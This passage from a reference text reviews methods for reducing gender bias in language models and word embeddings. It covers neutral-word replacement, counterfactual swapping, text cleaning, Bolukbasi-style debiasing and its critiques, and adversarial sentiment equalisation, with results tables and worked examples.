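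The dictionary check was meant to remove rare words, slang and sexual terms. Slang and sexual terms are central to Schulz's argument about words for women, so the catalogue leaves out much of the vocabulary that matters most here. The check removed 23 of the 47 words ending in "-girl", compared with 5 of the 42 ending in "-woman" and 33 of the 271 ending in "-man". Some of the 23 were probably just rare. A few sexual terms, including "callgirl" and "callboy", passed because BabelNet had an entry for them, and both of these became "sex worker". "Spinster" and "mistress" were never candidates, because they have none of the endings.

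Some neutral variants needed only a new ending, such as "chairperson". Others needed a different noun, such as "assassin" for "hitman" and "performer" for "showgirl". A few choices preserve a difference between the sexes, such as "feminine" for "girlish" but "childish" for "boyish". "Madwoman" became "maniac", which is gender-neutral but still insulting.

The catalogue also affects words for men far more than words for women. In the sample, "spokesman" occurred 44,004 times, "spokeswoman" 14,044 times and "showgirl" 46 times. Replacing these words mainly reduces the use of male words as the default and does little to change how texts describe women. For example, a passage about a showgirl's legs becomes one about a performer's legs.

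### Three models before and after

Bartl and Leavy built the training set from text on news sites, other web pages and Wikipedia, keeping only the lines that contained a word they could replace. This left about 514,000 words and punctuation marks. They replaced only the nouns in one version of the set, and also changed "he" and "she" to "they" in a second. "He told newsmen" became "He told reporters" in the first version and "They told reporters" in the second.

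They used these sets for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a small amount of text. Each model went through the text once or three times. They then ran three tests:

- **CrowS-Pairs** has 262 pairs of sentences about gender, such as "Women don't know how to drive" and the same sentence about men. The score is the share of pairs in which the model favours the stereotype, so 50% is ideal.
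- **HONEST** is the test described earlier that counts hurtful completions, so 0% is ideal.
- **RedditBias** compares how predictable a model finds paired sentences from Reddit, for example about a mother or a father who is devoted to cleaning. A negative score indicates stereotyping.

| Test and model | Before | Nouns, one pass | Nouns and pronouns, one pass | Nouns, three passes | Nouns and pronouns, three passes |
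|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, GPT-2 | 56.9% | 55.0% | 55.0% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs, Phi-1.5 | 55.7% | 51.2% | 50.8% | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| CrowS-Pairs, RoBERTa | 60.2% | 50.2% | 56.3% | 52.9% | 49.0% |
| HONEST, GPT-2 | 14.0% | 10.1% | 10.7% | 11.0% | 12.4% |
| HONEST, Phi-1.5 | 7.9% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 8.4% | 9.3% |
| HONEST, RoBERTa | 3.5% | 4.4% | 4.0% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| RedditBias, GPT-2 | −1.28 | −2.01 | −0.77 | −1.54 | −1.54 |
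| RedditBias, Phi-1.5 | −1.83 | −2.06 | −2.26 | −2.72 | −2.71 |
| RedditBias, RoBERTa | −0.50 | −0.56 | −2.62 | −1.61 | 0.22 |

Bartl and Leavy conclude that the method reduces stereotyping overall. The CrowS-Pairs results support this, since all twelve retrained versions moved closer to 50%. But only six improved on HONEST, and only two on RedditBias. Some improvements are also small. GPT-2's best result on CrowS-Pairs, for example, is a change in seven sentence pairs.

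The HONEST scores in the table combine sentences about women and men, so they do not show whether the models produced fewer sexual insults for women. Bartl and Leavy also did not fine-tune the models on the same text without the replacements, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the neutral words.

### Finding gendered words in dictionary definitions

Searching for endings misses words such as "nun". An earlier method, from *Towards Lexical Gender Inference* (Bartl and Leavy, 2022), finds these by looking up definitions in Merriam-Webster, Dictionary.com and WordNet. A program reads the first 20 words of each of the first four definitions and counts words from five pairs, such as "woman" and "man". It labels the noun female if there are more female words and neutral if the counts are equal. The noun's final label is the one that most of the dictionaries produce.

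Merriam-Webster defines a nun as "a woman belonging to a religious order", which contains one female word and no male words, so the program labels "nun" female. WordNet defines a widow as a woman whose husband is dead. Because "woman" counts as female and "husband" as male, the program labels "widow" neutral.

The method was 87% accurate on a hand-made list of 134 words and 84% accurate on 515 nouns from Wikipedia. The second figure may be too high, because the researchers tested only nouns that the program had labeled as gendered using at least one of the three dictionaries. Gendered words that it missed with all three did not count as errors.

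Many of the mistakes came from the dictionaries. The program labelled "nurse" female because of its dictionary definitions, and "crew" male because one of WordNet's definitions mentioned a team of men. Revised entries, such as those in Open English Wordnet, could prevent some of these errors. The program also doesn't distinguish between senses of a word. "Colt" is male when it means a young horse but not when it means a pistol, and "master" can mean a man with servants or an academic degree.

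Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, instead asked the language model GPT-4.1 for 300 words for each sex, repeated the request 15 times, and checked the most frequent results by hand. They rejected stereotyped words such as "nurse" and ambiguous pairs such as "manager" and "manageress", and kept 142 pairs.

In a 50-million-word collection, extending the word list beyond the 30 most common words hardly changed the measured balance between mentions of women and men. But a list that stops at 30 could leave out rare words such as "spinster", which are the most likely to have negative connotations.

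### Adding sentences with the gender swapped

Researchers can balance gender in the training text instead of removing it. In counterfactual data augmentation, a program copies each sentence that contains a gendered word, swaps the word for its counterpart, and adds the copy to the text. For example, if the text contains "She is a nurse", the program adds "He is a nurse".

Suppose a text mentions nurses in 100 sentences, 80 with "she" and 20 with "he" (invented figures). Copying and swapping all of them adds 80 sentences with "he" and 20 with "she":

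share with "she" = (80 + 20) / 200 = 50%

Adding a copy of each sentence with the gendered words swapped stops "nurse" from predicting either pronoun. This doubles the length of the text, so some researchers replace sentences instead of adding copies. The gap in false alarms between women and men nearly disappeared when the abuse detector described earlier was trained on swapped copies.

The program has to know which word is the counterpart. "Her" becomes "his" in "her book" but "him" in "I saw her", so it needs to work out the grammar first. Other problems are harder to solve, as these invented sentences show:

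| Original | After swapping | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| He has a master's degree. | She has a mistress's degree. | The word has another sense without gender. |
| The law grandfathers older cars. | The law grandmothers older cars. | Only one word in the pair has this meaning. |
| The milkmaid sang in the barn. | The milkman sang in the barn. | The two jobs are different. |
| He is a contented bachelor. | She is a contented spinster. | One word is insulting and the other is not. |
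| She had surgery on her uterus. | He had surgery on his uterus. | "Uterus" has no male counterpart. |
| He was the first man on the Moon. | She was the first woman on the Moon. | The new sentence is false. |

Bartl and Leavy's 2022 list of gendered words has several uneven pairs, including "milkman" and "milkmaid", "bachelor" and "spinster", and "swain" and "nymph". It gives "renter" as the neutral word for "landlord" and "landlady", although many people would understand "renter" to mean the tenant.

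The effect on "spinster" is hard to judge. Swapping puts the word into sentences that were about bachelors, where the context is friendlier, so a model might treat it as less negative. But swapping also adds uses of a word that many women would find insulting, in sentences that few people would write.

Görge and colleagues measured how often swapping goes wrong in real text. They compared a simple version, which swapped words at random, with a more careful one, which skipped sentences that seemed historical or political, used a language model to choose most of the replacements, and then used it to check the grammar and the facts. One person judged 100 results from each version and found 40% of the simple version's decisions correct, compared with 77% of the careful version's. Leaving a sentence unchanged counted as correct if a swap would have caused an error, and the careful version changed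 fewer than half as many sentences as the simple one.

### Whether cleaner text makes models less biased

The careful swaps were the last step of a larger process for cleaning text. Görge and colleagues used the 50-million-word collection that Bartl and Leavy had assembled. They first counted the gendered words and found that about 72% were male. A language model then flagged possible stereotypes, and a larger one rated how strongly each was worded. The researchers deleted 13,452 sentences with high ratings and swapped some male words for female ones. After the careful swaps, the split between male and female words was about 58% to 42%.

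The stereotype filter checks only sentences that contain a word from the list of gendered words. Görge and colleagues acknowledge that it could miss a claim that "bitches" can't drive, because the list has no such words. Their method therefore misses some of the most hostile language about women, as does the dictionary check of 2024.

They fine-tuned three newer models on the cleaned text. Unlike Bartl and Leavy, they also fine-tuned each model on unchanged text of about the same length. They included the neutral text from the 2024 study as a further comparison. These are the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B:

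| Text used for fine-tuning | General ability (HellaSwag) | CrowS-Pairs | HONEST | RedditBias | Stereotyped answers (BBQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 64.1% | 14.7% | −4.75 | 0.112 |
| Unchanged text | 53.6% | 60.3% | 12.4% | −1.16 | 0.016 |
| Neutral text from 2024 | 54.9% | 64.1% | 14.6% | −1.47 | 0.155 |
| Stereotypes removed, simple swaps | 54.0% | 63.1% | 11.7% | −1.41 | 0.056 |
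| Stereotypes removed, careful swaps | 54.6% | 62.5% | 12.1% | −1.55 | 0.077 |

For HellaSwag, higher is better. For RedditBias and BBQ, the ideal score is zero.

Both swapped versions appeared less biased than the original model on all four tests, but the version trained on unchanged text did better than either of them on three of the four. Training on the neutral text did not change the CrowS-Pairs score and barely changed the HONEST score. The 2024 study's gains on CrowS-Pairs could therefore have come largely from fine-tuning, though that study used different models and a much smaller set of text.

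Results for the two smaller models were also inconsistent. Each version had only one score, so small differences could be due to chance. The large Llama model lost five to six percentage points of general ability, but this also happened with unchanged text, so the cleaning did not cause the loss.

The effect was clearer in a simpler test, in which the models completed sentences such as "The nurse is a" for ten stereotypically female jobs and ten stereotypically male ones. For the male jobs, about 79% of the gendered words in the original Llama model's answers were male. The share was 80% after training on unchanged text and 53% after training on the careful swaps.

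Results for the female jobs did not improve. The female share was 71% in the original model, 60% after training on unchanged text and 74% after the careful swaps. This is probably because the program replaced male words with female ones but not the reverse, so the training text had more female engineers but no additional male nurses.

Cleaner training text can therefore change a specific behavior in a model if it contains enough examples of the alternative, but there is little evidence so far that it makes the model less biased in general. In Herbert and colleagues' study of emotion labels, for example, training on matched descriptions nearly closed most of the gender gaps on that one task.

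These experiments all start with a model already trained on a vast amount of uncleaned text. Görge and colleagues suggest that a small set of cleaner text may be too little to undo the effects of that training, and recommend cleaning the original training text as well. Testing this would require training the same model from the start twice, once on the original text and once on the cleaned text, which is expensive. Even a model trained on cleaned text could come to treat women and men differently after further training. For example, training to follow instructions made many models' replies harsher to men who admitted bad behaviour.

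### Removing the gender direction from embeddings

Altering embeddings avoids rewriting any text. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, searched embeddings trained on Google News for pairs of words that differ in the same way as "she" and "he". They found "nurse" and "surgeon", and also report that "whore" was to "she" as "coward" was to "he".

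Their method has three steps:

1. **Find the gender direction.** They took ten pairs, such as "she" and "he", subtracted one embedding from the other in each, and calculated the main direction that the differences share. They call it *g*. Using several pairs reduces the influence of odd meanings, such as "man" for people in general.
2. **Neutralise.** They removed the part of each neutral word that lies along *g* and rescaled the rest to length 1.
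3. **Equalise.** They adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that the two words differ only along *g*.

For a neutral word w, the second step is:

new w = ( w − (w · g) g ) / | w − (w · g) g |

In this invented example, each word's embedding has three numbers, and the first is its component along the gender direction. "She" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "he" is (−0.6, 0.8, 0).

| Embedding of "nurse" | Closeness to "she" | Closeness to "he" |
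|---|---|---|
| Before: (0.28, 0.96, 0) | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| After: (0, 1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Equalising is necessary because words in a pair can differ in other ways. In the Google News embeddings, "babysit" was much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather". The third step averages the parts of the two words that have nothing to do with gender. If ν is that average, the new embeddings are:

ν + √(1 − |ν|²) g and ν − √(1 − |ν|²) g

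"Babysit", once neutralised, is then equally close to both.

The sentiment lexicon method described at the start of this reference scores a word by its closeness to V⁺ − V⁻, the average vector of the positive seed words minus that of the negative ones. If all the seeds have been neutralised, that difference has no component along *g*. "Wife" and "husband", once equalised, differ only along *g*, so they get the same score.

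The guarantee covers only the pairs on the list. Adding "spinster" and "bachelor" would give them equal scores too, but it would also average their other associations. Averaging "mistress" and "master" would mix up a lover and an employer. Bolukbasi and colleagues give the example of "to grandfather a regulation", where "grandfather" has a meaning that "grandmother" lacks, and equalising the two would blur it. They also tried a gentler version that keeps more of the original differences, but it removed fewer stereotypes.

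Ten crowd workers judged each of 150 word pairs that the program produced as analogies. The share of pairs in which most workers saw a stereotype fell from 19% before the change to 6% after it. When the researchers asked for the female equivalent of "doctor", the answer changed from "nurse" to "physician". The embeddings did about as well as before on standard tests of word meaning.

### Recovering what the method removed

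Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that removing the gender direction from word embeddings left most of the gender information in place. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", which had also been associated with women. Removing one direction changes the distances between such words very little.

They tested Bolukbasi and colleagues' embeddings and a version of GloVe that other researchers had trained to keep gender in a single number, which users can delete. In one experiment, they took the 500 words that had leaned most strongly towards each sex before the correction and had a program sort all 1,000 into two groups by similarity alone. In another, they trained a classifier on 1,000 such words and used it to predict the original leaning of 4,000 others. Random guessing would be right half the time.

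| Experiment | Google News, before | Google News, corrected | GloVe, before | GloVe, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting into two groups | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifying unseen words | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Software can usually treat women differently without relying on the word "she". Gonen and Goldberg describe a program that ranks job applications. If it has learned from past decisions to favor certain typically male words, it can also favor similar words, even if none of them is close to "he" in the embedding.

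Some of the remaining similarity, though, comes from shared subject matter rather than prejudice. The words that had leaned most strongly towards women included "bra", "breastfeeding" and "mums". Bolukbasi and colleagues had made a similar point about "mathematician" and "geometry", which both lean male but would be close anyway. A method that separated all such words would damage the embeddings. The 92.5% therefore shows that a program can still recover gender, but it overstates how much stereotyping remains.

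Judging by the experiments, correcting one direction in the embeddings would probably leave most of the sexual words associated with "girl" in web text close to one another.

### Giving words for groups equal sentiment

In *Reducing sentiment polarity for demographic attributes in word embeddings using adversarial learning*, Sweeney and Najafian (2020) targeted sentiment instead of gender. Of the remedies, this one most directly addresses the original complaint about sentiment lexicons, because it changes how positively or negatively software rates the word for a group.

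They first need to measure the problem. The lecture *Identifying and Mitigating Unintended Demographic Bias in Machine Learning for NLP*, by Nakeshimana, explains their approach. A classifier learns from the embeddings of ordinary positive and negative words, then estimates the probability that each word for a group is negative. The measure compares these probabilities with a perfectly even distribution. If pᵢ is each word's share of the total and there are n words, the score is:

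score = Σ pᵢ × ln(n × pᵢ)

Suppose the classifier gives "wife" a 30% probability of being negative and "husband" 20% (invented figures). Their shares of the total are 0.6 and 0.4, so the score is 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 = 0.02. The score would be 0 if both probabilities were 25% or if both were 90%, so the measure detects unequal treatment but not negativity shared by both words.

Sweeney and Najafian correct the embeddings with adversarial learning. One part of the system is trained to predict sentiment from the embedding of a group word, while another adjusts the embedding to make this harder without changing the word's meaning too much. In the example, "wife" and "husband" would both move towards a point midway between positive and negative.

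The lecture mainly uses nationalities such as "American" and "Mexican" as examples, not words for women. Nakeshimana reports that a program for detecting toxic comments gave better results across groups when it used the corrected embeddings. Equal sentiment would solve only part of the problem for women. "Girl" could have a neutral score and still be close to pornographic words in the embedding, or still be associated with a favourable stereotype such as "caring".

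Adversarial learning can also leave traces of the information it is meant to remove. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, used it to hide facts about the writers of texts. The classifier used during training guessed these facts no better than chance, but a new one trained afterwards did much better on the same data. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, in *Adversarial removal of demographic attributes revisited*, later found that such a classifier worked poorly on new texts, so some of what it had recovered was specific to the original data. Nobody seems to have repeated this check for the experiments of Gonen and Goldberg, who tested their classifier on new words but in the same embeddings.

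Reducing bias in word embeddings may not reduce it in the software built on them. Görge and colleagues cite research by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues in which reducing bias in the embeddings either did not reduce the software's bias or made it worse.
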